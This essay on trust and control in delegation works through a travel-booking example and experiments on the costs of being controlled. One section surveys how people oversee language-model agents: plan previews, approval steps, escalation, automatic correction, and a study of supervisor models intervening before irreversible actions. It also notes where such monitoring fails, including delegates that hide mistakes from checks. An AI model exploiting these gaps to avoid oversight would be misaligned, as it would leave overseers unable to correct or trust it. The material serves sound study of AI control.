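An organiser who asks about the booking every evening, but has no money or authority to change it, is only monitoring. The organiser can't fix the booking this way, but can still move the talk to Tuesday if the speaker will be late, and learn whether to ask this secretary again next year.

An organiser who intervenes without monitoring does not know whether the intervention is needed. Buying a second ticket every time protects against a forgotten booking, but wastes the fare whenever the secretary remembered to book.

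Let s be the probability that the secretary succeeds without help, d the probability that the organiser discovers a failure in time, and r the probability that the organiser can then put it right. The speaker arrives with probability

s + (1 − s) × d × r

If d or r is zero, control adds nothing. With s at 0.68 (roughly the degree of trust in the earlier example), d at 0.9 and r at 0.8, control raises the chance of success to 0.91. The formula holds only if the organiser never spoils a booking that would have worked.

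### Who holds the control

For simplicity, Falcone and Castelfranchi assume that a single agent does the checking. That leaves four possibilities:

- The delegator: the organiser asks to see the ticket.
- The delegate: the organiser leaves it to the secretary to make sure that everything is in order.
- A third party: the organiser asks a colleague in the speaker's department to find out whether she has a ticket.
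- Nobody: the organiser does not check and asks no one else to.

The two parties may settle this openly, or it may follow from their roles and past dealings.

A delegate that checks its own work will catch slips, such as a ticket for the wrong Monday, but is less likely to catch a misunderstanding. The secretary compares the ticket with what she took the request to mean, so if she misunderstood the request, the ticket can still look right to her. Software has the same problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on software agents, reports that a model's errors of judgement tend to coincide with its errors in the work when it is the only judge of that work. Having a colleague check avoids this, but the organiser must then trust the colleague to do so.

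Nobody may be in control, by accident, if the organiser and the secretary each assume that the other is following the strike news. Different people may also do the monitoring and the intervening. The speaker may be the first to notice that she has no ticket, while only the organiser can pay for one, so control works only if she tells the organiser.

### Where the information comes from

A delegator can watch the work, ask for reports or inspect results. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish direct monitoring, in which the delegator asks the delegate for updates, from indirect monitoring, in which it infers progress from changes in an environment they share. For example, an organiser who can see the speaker's online calendar may notice a flight appear there without asking the secretary. A missing flight is harder to interpret, because the secretary may enter flights late.

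Reports depend on their writers' honesty and attention, so delegators often ask for evidence from another source. Bons, Dignum and colleagues (2000), in *A Formal Analysis of Auditing Principles for Electronic Trade Procedures*, studied this problem among trading partners who have no prior reason to trust one another. These partners can exchange documents to verify that each has done its part. An airline's receipt gives the organiser this kind of evidence because it comes from the airline and not from the secretary.

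A software delegate can sometimes show its reasoning as well as its results, though Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it. Other delegates have good reasons to show less. If the speaker's diary is confidential, a travel office that both sides trust could confirm only that she has a ticket that gets her there by six. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar arrangements for long chains of delegation. If the secretary passes the booking to a travel agent, the secretary monitors the agent and sends the organiser a signed summary, and the organiser needs to know only how well the secretary monitors.

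### Five ways to intervene

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish five interventions by what happens to the delegated task.

| Intervention | What changes | The speaker's travel |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The delegate's work ends | The organiser cancels the talk and tells the secretary not to book |
| Taking over | The delegator does some or all of the task | The organiser books the outward journey and leaves the return to the secretary |
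| Correcting | The delegate gets a different task | "Book a train, not the 14:10" |
| Respecifying | The task stays, with tighter or looser instructions | "Any direct flight" becomes "the 14:10", or the reverse |
| Repairing | The delegate's work stands, and someone adds what is missing | The flight lands 80 km away, and the organiser sends a car |

These interventions need different powers. The organiser can stop or correct the secretary only if she accepts instructions, but may need only a car to repair her work. Taking over requires being able to do the task, and delegators often delegate because they can't. An organiser who cannot book the trip has to find another delegate, which takes time. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a clause in the agreement that names a backup agent to take over if the first one misses a deadline.

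An organiser who takes over without also stopping the secretary may end up paying for two tickets.

Monitoring may reveal reasons to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues list some that arise outside the delegate's work, such as a change in what the delegator wants, a rise in the price of something the task needs or a more urgent job, and others that arise within it, such as the delegate overspending, failing a check or not responding. They recommend choosing the response mainly by whether the damage can be undone. If a refundable booking goes wrong, the delegator can immediately hand the job to someone else. If the delegate is about to make a serious and irreversible mistake, the delegator should stop the work or call in a person. They also warn that if the delegator switches too readily, a task can bounce back and forth between two barely competent delegates, and they propose waiting periods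 to prevent this.

### When a check comes too late

An organiser can check the secretary's work at fixed times, such as six every evening, or at certain stages, such as after she chooses a flight but before she pays, and again when the ticket arrives. Checking at fixed times doesn't require knowing how she works, but the checks may come at moments when they are useless. If she chooses and pays for a flight within ten minutes on Friday morning, the organiser who checks that evening will find that she has already bought a non-refundable ticket.

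Checking by phase lets the organiser check the work just before money is spent. But she has to know what the phases are, and in an open delegation the secretary makes the plan. Unless the secretary shares it, the organiser can only name phases that nearly every plan will have, such as spending money.

The last phase, the finished result, is often the worst one to check on its own. The organiser wanted the speaker in town by seven on Monday evening, and the most reliable test of that is to meet her at the station at seven. By then, nobody can do anything about a failure. If D is the deadline and f is the time needed to put a failure right, a check at time t can save the result only if

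t + f ≤ D

If a replacement journey takes six hours from booking to arrival, the last useful check is at one o'clock on Monday afternoon. A check on Thursday is too early, because the pilots don't call the strike until Friday. Regular checks must therefore be frequent enough for one to fall between Friday's announcement and Monday lunchtime. Inspecting only the result is reasonable when the work is easy to redo. For example, an organiser who delegates a draft of the programme can read it and send it back.

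### Influencing control and safety control

*Trust and control* distinguishes two functions of control. Influencing control aims to prevent violations or mistakes, and safety control aims to prevent damage once one has happened.

Influencing control works through the delegate's beliefs. If the secretary believes that the organiser will ask for the ticket on Friday, she has a reason to book by then. The organiser doesn't need the power to replace the ticket, and can skip the check on a given Friday. But the secretary has to believe there will be a check and care about its outcome, so this kind of control doesn't work on a booking script. People do care about being checked, though not always in the way the person checking hopes.

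Safety control requires the delegator to get information in time and be able to act on it. It does not depend on what the delegate believes, so it works equally well on the script and on a secretary who does not know anyone is checking.

One check can serve both functions. In the formula above, influencing control changes s, the delegate's own chance of success, and safety control adds the rest. Suppose that knowing about the check raises the secretary's chance from 0.68 to 0.75. If the organiser cannot intervene, the chance of success stays at 0.75. If the organiser can intervene, with the same d and r as before, it rises to 0.93.

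Accountants and compliance officers use an older distinction between preventive and detective controls. InfoQ's *Capturing Compliance Requirements* gives authorisations, supervisory approval and segregation of duties (splitting a transaction so that no one person handles all of it) as examples of preventive controls. Detective controls uncover violations that have already happened, for example by comparing a bank statement with the receipts. The US government's audit office, GAO (2025), emphasised preventive controls when it revised its internal-control standards for federal agencies.

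Influencing control looks like prevention, and safety control looks like detection, but the two distinctions do not line up:

| Control over the travel budget | Preventive or detective? | Influencing or safety? |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser must approve the fare before the secretary pays | Preventive | Safety, and also influencing if she chooses with the approval in mind |
| The organiser tells her that someone will read every receipt | Detective | Influencing, and also safety if the fare is refundable |
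| The organiser reads the receipts without telling her | Detective | Safety if the fare is refundable, otherwise only a lesson for next time |
| The conference card declines any fare over €600 | Preventive | Safety, carried out by the bank's computer |

A control is preventive if it acts before the violation and detective if it acts after. It is an influencing control if it works through the delegate's mind and a safety control if it does not. Approval is a safety control because it catches a bad choice before the choice does any harm. The distinction between influencing and safety control matters most when the delegate is a machine, because a preventive control that works only by deterrence will have no effect.

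### Control without an agreement

In weak delegation, the secretary has never heard of the organiser. Nobody has asked her for reports, so she sends none, and the organiser can only observe, for instance by looking at the speaker's public calendar. The organiser can keep the control, give it to a colleague or do without it, but cannot assign it to the secretary. At most, the organiser can rely on her habit of checking her own bookings, which is also weak delegation.

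To stop, correct or respecify her work, the organiser would have to communicate with her or influence her, so the delegation would no longer be weak. The organiser can still make a repair by sending a car, or take over by buying a ticket, which ends the delegation.

Influencing control is also unavailable. It requires her to believe that somebody is watching, and an organiser who gives her that belief to affect her work has begun to influence her. Weak delegators therefore have only safety control, which they probably need more than other delegators do, since they cannot expect a warning.

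### How people oversee software agents

People who delegate to language-model agents use most of the same kinds of control, and some settle them in advance. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes plan previews, which show the intended steps before the agent starts, and step confirmations, which make the agent wait for approval before an irreversible or ambiguous action. It also describes ways for the user to interrupt, pause or take over. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds escalation, in which the agent works alone until a warning sign, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes it stop and ask. It also covers review after an action and hooks, pieces of code that run automatically at set events, such as when the agent writes a file.

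Suppose a booking agent arranges the speaker's trip:

| Form of oversight | What the organiser can learn | What the organiser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Plan preview | The agent intends to fly her in on Monday | Change the plan, but not catch a wrong date typed later |
| Approval before payment | The flight, date and fare | Reject or correct the booking |
| Automatic check | The fare is over the limit | Nothing in person, but the program can block the payment |
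| Pause or takeover | How the work is going, if the organiser is watching | Stop the agent or finish the booking by hand |
| Log or later review | What the agent did and in what order | Repair what is reversible, and give better instructions next time |

An application can set checkpoints where the agent must wait for a review. According to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the agent may also ask for a review when it is unsure what the user meant, and the program that coordinates several agents may call for one when costs rise or an agent behaves oddly. These three routes roughly correspond to control by the delegator, the delegate and a third party.

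Some automatic checks also correct the agent. The system in *AgentTether* (2026) measures how far each action strays from the user's current intention, with the most sensitive thresholds for destructive actions. A language model confirms the high-risk cases. The system then adds a correction to the result of the agent's last tool call, so the agent reads it before deciding what to do next.

None of these forms is enough alone. A person who approves only the plan cannot catch a small error in one step, according to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, and a person who sees every step may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the result is "notification rather than control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve every action in a long task,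 so it combines approval at chosen points with general monitoring, review in batches and help from other AI systems. Reviewers also need to see the evidence, the proposed action and whatever remains uncertain, and to have the authority to pause, reject or resume the work, according to *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025). An approval button is a control only if the agent acts after a yes and stops after a no, and tests in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) found that existing software does not always guarantee either.

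*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured what a single intervention can achieve. Small language models did back-office jobs for a simulated online shop, such as working out refunds for late deliveries, and Canale and Soulis selected 62 runs that failed reliably and 25 that succeeded reliably. Five models of similar or larger size then acted as supervisors, reading the recorded runs step by step without knowing how they would end. Once per run, just before an irreversible action such as a refund or an email, a supervisor could replace that action with another. Canale and Soulis then restored the shop to that moment and had the original agent continue, either from the replacement or, for comparison, from its own action.

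The interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, depending on the supervisor. This was purely safety control, because the agents had made their mistakes before any supervisor looked. The supervisors stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs (d was close to 1), but fewer than half of their corrections rescued the job (r was below a half). They also interrupted between one and eight of the 25 good runs, with almost no harm. The sizes of these effects may not carry over to other work, because the researchers chose runs whose outcomes were unusually predictable.

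Corrections could come too early or too late. When one of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol, could read a whole failed run and choose where to correct it, its corrections added 45 points, compared with 28 when it had to correct the run at the final step. As a live supervisor it added only 31, partly, it seems, because it intervened early. Four in five of its live interventions made the agent read a document or an order instead of redoing the action it was about to take, and the agent could then go on to make the same mistake.

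## Does control replace trust or add to it?

Castelfranchi and Falcone partly accept the view that control replaces trust, so that a delegator with enough of one can do without the other. On this view, an organiser who asks the secretary for the speaker's ticket would seem not to trust her fully. But Castelfranchi and Falcone also argue that arranging a check gives the organiser more broad trust, meaning a stronger expectation that the speaker will arrive one way or another.

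### The case for substitution

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another, based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Being vulnerable means having something to lose. An organiser who has paid €1,500 for a hall is vulnerable if the secretary forgets, but one who could put the talk online at no cost is hardly vulnerable.

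Control can remove vulnerability. In an example from the same article, an employee cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. He appears to trust the colleague, but he cooperates only because he faces no risk. Mayer and colleagues similarly note that a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but his staff are less willing to bring him any. Strong controls can likewise make a person predictable to someone who would never rely on that person without them.

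Under this definition, an organiser who is able to check can still trust, because trust is measured by what the organiser would risk without counting on a check. Control lowers the risk, so the organiser needs less trust before going ahead. Conversely, Mayer and colleagues conclude that trust has to take the place of supervision in self-directed teams, where managers cannot observe everyone's work.

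Control may be a poor replacement, though. Mayer and colleagues cite Sim Sitkin and Nancy Roth, who in 1993 described legalistic remedies as weak, impersonal substitutes for trust that can make an organisation look legitimate but often don't work. The conference suggests one reason, since a written agreement could entitle the organiser to compensation for the hall but wouldn't provide the audience with a speaker.

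In 1998, T. K. Das and Bing-Sheng Teng, who studied alliances between firms, described trust and control as two separate sources of confidence. They defined confidence as how certain a firm is that its partner will cooperate. A firm with little trust in its partner can gain confidence through control, and a firm with both is more confident than it would be with either alone. They added that the controls a firm chooses can affect how much it trusts its partner.

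"Control replaces trust" can mean that the two cannot coexist, that control lowers the amount of trust a delegator needs, or that control destroys existing trust. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Castelfranchi and Falcone's answer

*Trust and control* makes four claims about the relation, and Falcone and Castelfranchi (2002), in *Issues of trust and control on agent autonomy*, repeat them:

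- Control opposes strict trust, which is trust in the delegate's own willingness and competence.
- Control adds to broad trust, and can make it sufficient when strict trust alone would not be.
- Control needs new trust: in the controller or the means of control, in the delegate's response to being controlled, and sometimes in an authority that stands behind the control.
- Control can raise or lower strict trust itself, because it can make the delegate more or less reliable.

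Control opposes strict trust only in the sense that someone who checks is not relying on strict trust alone. They may still have a good deal of it. Suppose the organiser's strict trust in the secretary is 0.72, as in the original example, and the organiser asks to see the ticket. Asking doesn't lower the 0.72, but it suggests that the organiser thinks 0.72 is too little for this job.

Not every check comes from doubts about the delegate. An organiser who follows news of a pilots' strike is worried about the pilots, not the secretary. A treasurer who reads everybody's receipts reveals nothing about his opinion of the secretary. The stakes also matter. An organiser might check a booking they are 97 per cent sure of if a full hall depends on it, but leave a lunch order unchecked at 70 per cent. To infer distrust from a check, we would have to know what was at stake, how much time or money the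 check took and whether other delegates were treated the same way. A secretary who doesn't know these things may still feel distrusted.

So the claim seems right only when other things are equal: for the same job and the same effort of checking, a delegator who trusts more will control less. This is compatible with Mayer and colleagues' definition and much weaker than saying that trust ends where control begins.

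### The speaker's travel with and without control

The claim that control adds to broad trust is easiest to test with numbers. In the original example, the opportunity to travel (0.95), the secretary's ability (0.9) and her willingness (0.8) multiply to 0.684. (Willingness here covers both intending to book and sticking to it.)

Suppose the organiser adds safety control that catches 70 per cent of failures in time and repairs 80 per cent of those. It then rescues 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent, of the cases that would have gone wrong:

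0.684 + 0.316 × 0.56 = 0.861

If influencing control instead raises the secretary's willingness from 0.8 to 0.95, the product becomes 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.812. But if she resents the check and her willingness falls to 0.6, the product is 0.513.

| Arrangement | Secretary's willingness | Chance without repair | Chance with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does not know of any check | 0.80 | 0.684 | 0.861 |
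| The check encourages her | 0.95 | 0.812 | 0.917 |
| The check puts her off | 0.60 | 0.513 | 0.786 |

With repair, the organiser does better in every row and the secretary's reaction matters less. Encouragement adds 0.128 without repair and 0.056 with it, because the organiser would have repaired some of the prevented failures anyway. Resentment subtracts 0.171 without repair and 0.075 with it. Even the resentful secretary, with repair, does better than the original 0.684. The organiser would have done better to leave her alone only if her willingness had fallen below about 0.33.

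These figures assume that the three factors are independent, that the organiser never spoils a good booking, that control costs nothing, and that the organiser's estimates are correct. The last assumption matters most for the estimate of the secretary's reaction, because the organiser may not know in advance which row applies.

The calculation also assumes that the organiser can repair every kind of failure equally well. About 0.05 of the 0.316 comes from cases in which no transport is running, so a second ticket would not help. If the organiser can repair only the secretary's failures, safety control raises the chance to 0.833 instead of 0.861.

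The weakest assumption is that a secretary who dislikes the check will not hide her mistakes. If she does hide them, and the organiser catches only 40 per cent of failures instead of 70, then with her willingness at 0.6 the chance of success is 0.513 + 0.487 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.669, slightly lower than with no control. Control can therefore leave a delegator who relies on the delegate's reports with both worse work and worse information about it.

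### Is broad trust only a new name?

A critic could accept the whole table but deny that it has anything to do with trust. If broad trust is the expectation of success, taking any control into account, then anything that makes success more likely raises broad trust. Control would then add to trust by definition, and Castelfranchi and Falcone would only have changed what "trust" means.

Das and Teng's "confidence" is very close to broad trust, and their "trust" is close to strict trust, so one can translate most of one theory into the other. Mayer and colleagues would describe the rise in the chance of success from 0.684 to 0.861 as a fall in risk. All of them could agree that an organiser who needs a 0.8 chance of success should delegate with safety control and not without it.

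The broad notion also gives an odd result at the extreme. If an organiser thinks the secretary is useless but has a second ticket ready, broad trust is nearly complete, though the organiser does not trust the secretary at all. Castelfranchi and Falcone's own account of trust includes the belief that the goal will come about thanks to the delegate, and the second ticket does not depend on her. Of the 0.861 in the table, 0.177 comes from repairs. If the organiser makes the repair by ringing the secretary so that she books after all, the speaker still arrives thanks to her. If the organiser books instead, it is hard to see that part as trust in the delegate.

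Broad trust also fits poorly with Castelfranchi and Falcone's argument that trust is more than a probability. A total that counts flights, second tickets and the secretary's conscience in the same way looks very much like the probability they rejected. They replied to Williamson that a delegator needs the separate components, but that is a better reason to keep the components separate than to call their total "trust".

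Those who think control adds to trust could argue that a delegator who relies on a safeguard is trusting the safeguard. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, hold that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people, so an organiser can trust a refundable ticket. Mayer and colleagues restrict trust to parties whom the trustor sees as acting with volition. They also hold that people can cooperate with someone without trusting them, if that person's own motives will clearly lead them to do what is wanted. The secretary who always books the speaker's trips might be such a case, but Castelfranchi and Falcone count the organiser's belief in her habit as part of strict trust. The two sides therefore disagree even about a secretary whom nobody is checking, and part of their dispute over control is about which kinds of reliance count as trust.

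Another part of the question is factual. Control simply adds to strict trust only if the secretary remains as willing as before, and a definition cannot settle whether that happens.

### Who controls the controller?

Suppose the organiser is too busy to check the ticket and asks a colleague in the speaker's department to do it. The organiser now relies on the colleague to remember, read the date correctly and report honestly. If the organiser has the conference card decline any fare over €600, they rely on the bank, and if the safeguard is a contract, they rely on whoever would enforce it. Any check that depends on the secretary's answers requires the organiser to trust her to answer truthfully, which they did not need to do before. She can deserve that trust without being good at booking travel.

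This seems to start a regress. If the organiser could not rely on the secretary without a check, why could the organiser rely on the colleague without one? And if somebody has to check the colleague, somebody else has to check that person.

The regress starts only if trust always needs control, which Castelfranchi and Falcone do not claim. Control is added where strict trust is too weak for the task, and the colleague's task is different from the secretary's. Reading the date on a ticket is easier than finding a flight, so an organiser who doubts the secretary's planning may have no doubts about the colleague's ability to read the date.

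The chain of checks can stop early because further checkers add little. Suppose the colleague does the check properly nine times out of ten. Safety control then raises the chance of success from 0.684 to 0.843, instead of the 0.861 that a perfect check would give. A second person who catches half of the colleague's lapses raises it to 0.852, and a third who catches half of the remaining lapses raises it to about 0.857. Later checkers would add even less, and none could bring it above 0.861, so the organiser can reasonably stop at the first or second.

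The numbers are worse when the checkers tend to fail together. If the colleague checks only by asking the secretary whether she has booked, the colleague will be wrong whenever she is, and the person who checks the colleague may be too. A friend of the secretary might cover for her. In such cases, adding people to the chain gives the organiser hardly any more information.

The regress of checks is not a serious objection to the theory, but it does count against the idea that control could replace trust completely. Wherever the organiser stops checking, the last link is left unchecked. Even an organiser who inspects the ticket in person assumes that the airline will honour it. Durante (2010), in *What is the model of trust for multi-agent systems?*, builds this into a definition of trust as a relation between states of control and lack of control, and not only between agents. A delegator can,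 however, move its trust to something that deserves it more, for example from a secretary it has never met to an airline's booking system. That may be a large improvement, but an organiser who no longer worries about the secretary may easily conclude, wrongly, that they no longer need to trust anyone.

### When control changes the delegate

The substitution view conflicts most directly with the theory's claim that control can raise strict trust. According to the theory, control may make the delegate more willing, for example because she expects to be checked, or more effective, as when a question about the date shows the secretary that she had the wrong Monday.

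But it isn't obvious that the organiser now trusts *her* more. Mayer and colleagues would compare her to the colleague who behaves well because of the manager. The theory's own wording raises the same difficulty, because *Trust and control* describes strict trust as trust in the delegate's "autonomous willingness and competence", and willingness that lasts only as long as the check does is not very autonomous.

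One way to tell whether control has increased strict trust is to ask what would happen if the organiser stopped checking. If the secretary's willingness would drop from 0.95 back to 0.8, the organiser had 0.95 trust in a secretary under observation, and strict trust in the secretary herself did not change. If it would stay at 0.9, because she has got into the habit or has learned how much depends on the booking, then control did increase strict trust. The same test works for competence. A correction has a lasting effect if it teaches her to compare the date with the programme, but not if it only fixes the ticket.

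The organiser cannot run this test while still checking, so success under control is hard to interpret. *Trust Dynamics* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2004) argues that the delegator first has to interpret an outcome and decide what to attribute it to, so success does not always raise trust and failure does not always lower it.

Suppose the secretary is one of two types. The conscientious type books 95 per cent of the time, whether or not anybody checks. The other type books 95 per cent of the time when somebody checks, but only 50 per cent otherwise. If the organiser thinks she has a two-in-three chance of being conscientious, her willingness without a check is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.5, or the familiar 0.8. If she then books *without* a check, the chance that she is conscientious rises to 0.79, and the organiser can expect a willingness of about 0.86 next time. If she books under a check, the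 organiser learns nothing about her type, since both types are equally likely to book when checked. An organiser who always checks therefore gains no new reason to stop, even after years of perfect bookings.

Pure safety control does not have this drawback as long as the secretary doesn't know about it. An organiser who quietly reads the speaker's calendar sees how the secretary behaves when she thinks nobody is looking.

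Control can also lower strict trust by making the delegate less reliable. In one form of this, which psychologists and economists call crowding out, imposed control reduces the delegate's own motivation. Diego Gambetta, whom Mayer and colleagues quote, described another danger, that coercion may enforce cooperation in specific acts while making betrayal in others more likely. In a milder form, a secretary under close supervision might book every flight on time, which would improve the organiser's records of the work, but not bother to mention that the pilots are about to strike.

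### Giving up control on purpose

If control can make a delegate less reliable, giving it up might make them more reliable. For example, the organiser could put the secretary in charge of the travel and tell her that nobody will check her work.

Removing safety control might make the secretary more careful simply because she knows it is gone, even if she doesn't feel flattered or grateful. In the example, safety control rescues 56 per cent of failures, so a secretary who knows this expects that forgetting to book would leave the speaker stranded only 44 per cent of the time. If she cares about the speaker arriving, the control takes away more than half of that reason to be careful, and the organiser restores it by removing the control.

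The secretary may also respond to the trust itself. Vittorio Pelligra's *Trust Responsiveness* describes how being trusted can give a person a reason to be trustworthy. Pelligra uses this to explain behaviour that is puzzling in standard game theory, where a purely selfish player has no reason to honour trust once the other player has committed. Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2020 chapter says that people use trust as a signal, and also that trust cannot be reduced to reciprocity. If they are right, the secretary need not see the organiser's trust as a favour she has to return. She may just want to be the person the organiser takes her for. But if the organiser never meant to check and never told her so, she has received no signal.

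Without control, the chance of success is 0.95 × 0.9 × her willingness, so it cannot exceed 0.855 even if she is certain to try. Her willingness alone therefore cannot make up for losing the safety control in the first row of the table, which gives 0.861, because being more responsible does not make seats available on a full flight. Removing the check she resents, which gives 0.786 with repair, improves the chance of success if her willingness rises above about 0.92.

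This strategy does better if trust makes the secretary more open as well as more willing. Suppose her willingness rises to 0.9 and she reports half of her failures early enough for the organiser to repair 80 per cent of those reported. The chance of success is then 0.770 + 0.230 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.862, almost the same as under safety control. The organiser no longer checks her work but still learns of some problems because she reports them.

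Castelfranchi and Falcone describe how trust can create trust. An organiser who relies on the secretary without checking becomes vulnerable to her, which may lead her to trust the organiser in return, and people bring bad news more readily to someone they trust. Distrust can breed distrust too. But Castelfranchi and Falcone also allow that trusting someone can reduce that person's trust. An organiser who hands a stranger the conference card without asking any questions may look careless, and the stranger may wonder whether they will be paid. An organiser who asks sensible questions first may seem more trustworthy.

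Relying on someone can also make them less likely to do the task. A secretary with forty bookings to make might take "I won't be checking" to mean that this booking can wait. If her willingness dropped to 0.7, the chance of success would be about 0.60, lower than if the organiser had said nothing.

The organiser therefore has to estimate how the secretary will behave given how they rely on her, because the decision to rely partly determines her behaviour. Suppose the organiser will delegate only if the chance of success is at least 0.75. The original figures give 0.684, which is too low, but if open trust would raise her willingness to 0.9, the chance is 0.770 and the organiser will delegate. It can thus be reasonable to trust somebody whom one doesn't yet trust enough, provided that trusting them will make up the difference. The danger is wishful thinking, because an organiser who would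 rather not spend Friday checking has a motive to believe in the 0.9.

An organiser can sometimes avoid choosing between trusting the secretary and controlling her by controlling only the circumstances. For example, the organiser might tell her that they are holding a refundable train seat in case the pilots strike. This protects against a failure that would not be her fault. It guards against fewer problems than a full check would, but it gives her little reason to feel distrusted.

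Trust can also spread to third parties. Castelfranchi and Falcone suggest that when one agent trusts another, a third may come to trust the same agent, or to trust others more generally. If the conference treasurer sees that the organiser has stopped checking the secretary's bookings, he may stop reading her receipts. That is sensible if the organiser stopped because the secretary had a long record of good work, but less so if the aim was to make her feel responsible. If the organiser then takes the treasurer's ease as confirmation, both will become more confident in the secretary without any further checks on her work.

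## How does being controlled change a delegate's behaviour?

The secretary's reactions to being checked, encouragement in one case and resentment in another, were guesses. Economists have found both reactions in experiments, mostly with students in laboratories and sometimes with people doing paid work.

### The hidden costs of control

In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) paired people anonymously as delegator and delegate for a single decision. The delegate started with 120 points and the delegator with none. The delegate chose how many points to give up, and the delegator received twice that number. Giving up 40 left both with 80, while a delegate who cared only about money would give up as little as the rules allowed.

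Before the delegate chose how much to give, the delegator could leave the choice free or impose a minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the pair. Delegates stated what they would give in each case before learning the delegator's decision.

| Minimum available | Average gift if the delegator leaves the choice free | Average gift if the delegator imposes the minimum | Delegator's income, free and controlled |
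|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 50.2 and 24.4 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 46.0 and 35.0 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 | 34.8 and 50.8 |

Imposing a minimum of 5 halved the delegator's income, and a minimum of 10 reduced it by about a quarter. Only a minimum of 20 raised it. That gain is a little doubtful, because free delegates faced the same choices in all three groups but gave least in the third. Compared with the 25.1 that free delegates gave in the first group, a minimum of 20 gained the delegator almost nothing.

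A minimum forces selfish delegates to give more but can annoy others into giving less, which explains why a weak minimum can be worse than none. Suppose that three delegates in ten would give nothing if left free and the other seven would give 30 points each. A minimum of 10 gains 30 points from the selfish three but loses 20 for each of the others who is annoyed into giving only 10, so the delegator is worse off if two or more react that way. A minimum of 20 gains 60 points from the selfish three and loses only 10 for each annoyed delegate who gives just the minimum, so the delegator is worse off only if all seven react.

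Most of the delegates who reacted badly told Kosfeld and Falk that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. Further sessions, in which the rules of the experiment imposed the minimum instead of the delegator, helped to separate these two complaints. Delegates lost just as much freedom in these sessions, but they gave more than when the delegator had chosen to impose the minimum. The distrust they saw in the delegator's choice therefore seems to have mattered more than the limit itself.

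The delegates also interpreted the choice correctly, since delegators who imposed a minimum expected smaller gifts than those who did not. These delegators did receive smaller gifts, at least when the minimum was low, so they could easily conclude that their distrust had been justified. About a quarter of the delegators imposed a minimum when it was 5 or 10, and about half did when it was 20.

In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the minimum is a safety control, like a conference card that declines any fare over €600. But the delegate knows about it and who chose it, so it also influences the delegate in a way the delegator did not intend. The experiment involved no monitoring, so its results apply more directly to limits than to inspections or requests for reports.

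### How far the result held

Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the experiment four times, with 476 participants in all, and published the results in 2012. They used the low and medium minimums, which had done the most harm in the original. Some delegates still gave less under control, but the losses were usually too small to cancel what the delegator gained from controlling the selfish delegates.

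They also asked participants how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces with and without control. The answers were similar to those Kosfeld and Falk had collected, even though the behaviour was different. People apparently dislike control in much the same way everywhere, but their dislike does not always harm the delegator. This is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which employees say that supervision kills their motivation.

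The mixture of people in each sample could account for part of the difference. In the example above, three in ten delegates are selfish, and a minimum of 10 loses money once two of the others react badly. If six in ten are selfish, the minimum brings in 60 points, and the delegator breaks even when three of the remaining four react badly. Two experimenters could therefore see the same reaction among generous people and reach opposite conclusions about whether control benefits the delegator. Kosfeld and Falk's finding that some people respond to control by giving less is fairly secure, but their finding that control lowers the average amount given does not carry over to every group.

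The effect of control also depends on the setting. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer later compared people who played the game over the internet with people who played it in a laboratory, as a rough stand-in for working from home and working in an office. Control was significantly more effective over the internet, possibly because people feel less of a personal tie to someone they will never be in a room with, and so have less goodwill to withdraw.

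Other experiments varied how the control was introduced. Judd Kessler and Stephen Leider found in 2012 that when the two parties had an informal agreement about what each would do, a minimum they had both agreed to often did no harm. In a later experiment with informal agreements, a minimum still lowered the delegate's effort in the original one-sided form, but not when it bound both parties. Hidden costs were also smaller when the control did not single out one delegate, or when it protected something that already belonged to the delegator.

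### Watching people at work

A laboratory game lasts about an hour, and the delegates know they are being studied. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) studied employees who were not thinking about being studied, at the call centres of a company that raised donations by telephone. The employees earned more if more people pledged money, so they had a reason to report false pledges. To discourage this, the company called back some of the supposed donors.

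For the experiment, the company varied how much checking its employees experienced. For a while, false pledges seemed less likely to be discovered at some centres, but the company kept collecting its own information about them, so the researchers could see what callers did when they thought there was less checking.

Economists often assume that an employee is a "rational cheater" who shirks whenever the gain exceeds the expected punishment. Many of the callers behaved this way and reported more false pledges when checking declined, but many others did not change their behaviour. Employees who felt that the company generally treated them badly were more likely to take advantage of the reduced checking.

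Neither group shows crowding out. If checks had been reducing the callers' own honesty, some of them should have become more honest when the checks declined. For the callers who did not respond, monitoring seems to have been unnecessary. However, these employees had worked under checks for some time, so we can infer little from the experiment about what would happen if a company that had never checked anyone started doing so.

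Control can also worsen behaviour that the delegator does not monitor. *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring* reports a field experiment in which researchers hired students to identify euro coins. They monitored the quality of the work but not punctuality or theft. Monitoring improved quality only when the penalties for mistakes were harsh, but it made the students substantially less punctual regardless of the penalties. It did not affect theft, and about 10 per cent of the students stole coins.

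Whether the harsh version succeeded depends on how much punctuality matters, though a delegator who looked only at the monitored quality would have judged it a success. The students may have been retaliating against the researchers, or may have put their effort where somebody would notice it. The delegator loses punctuality either way. Monitoring punctuality too could solve the problem if the students only wanted their effort noticed, but it would stop a delegate who wants to retaliate only until the delegate found something else that nobody was monitoring.

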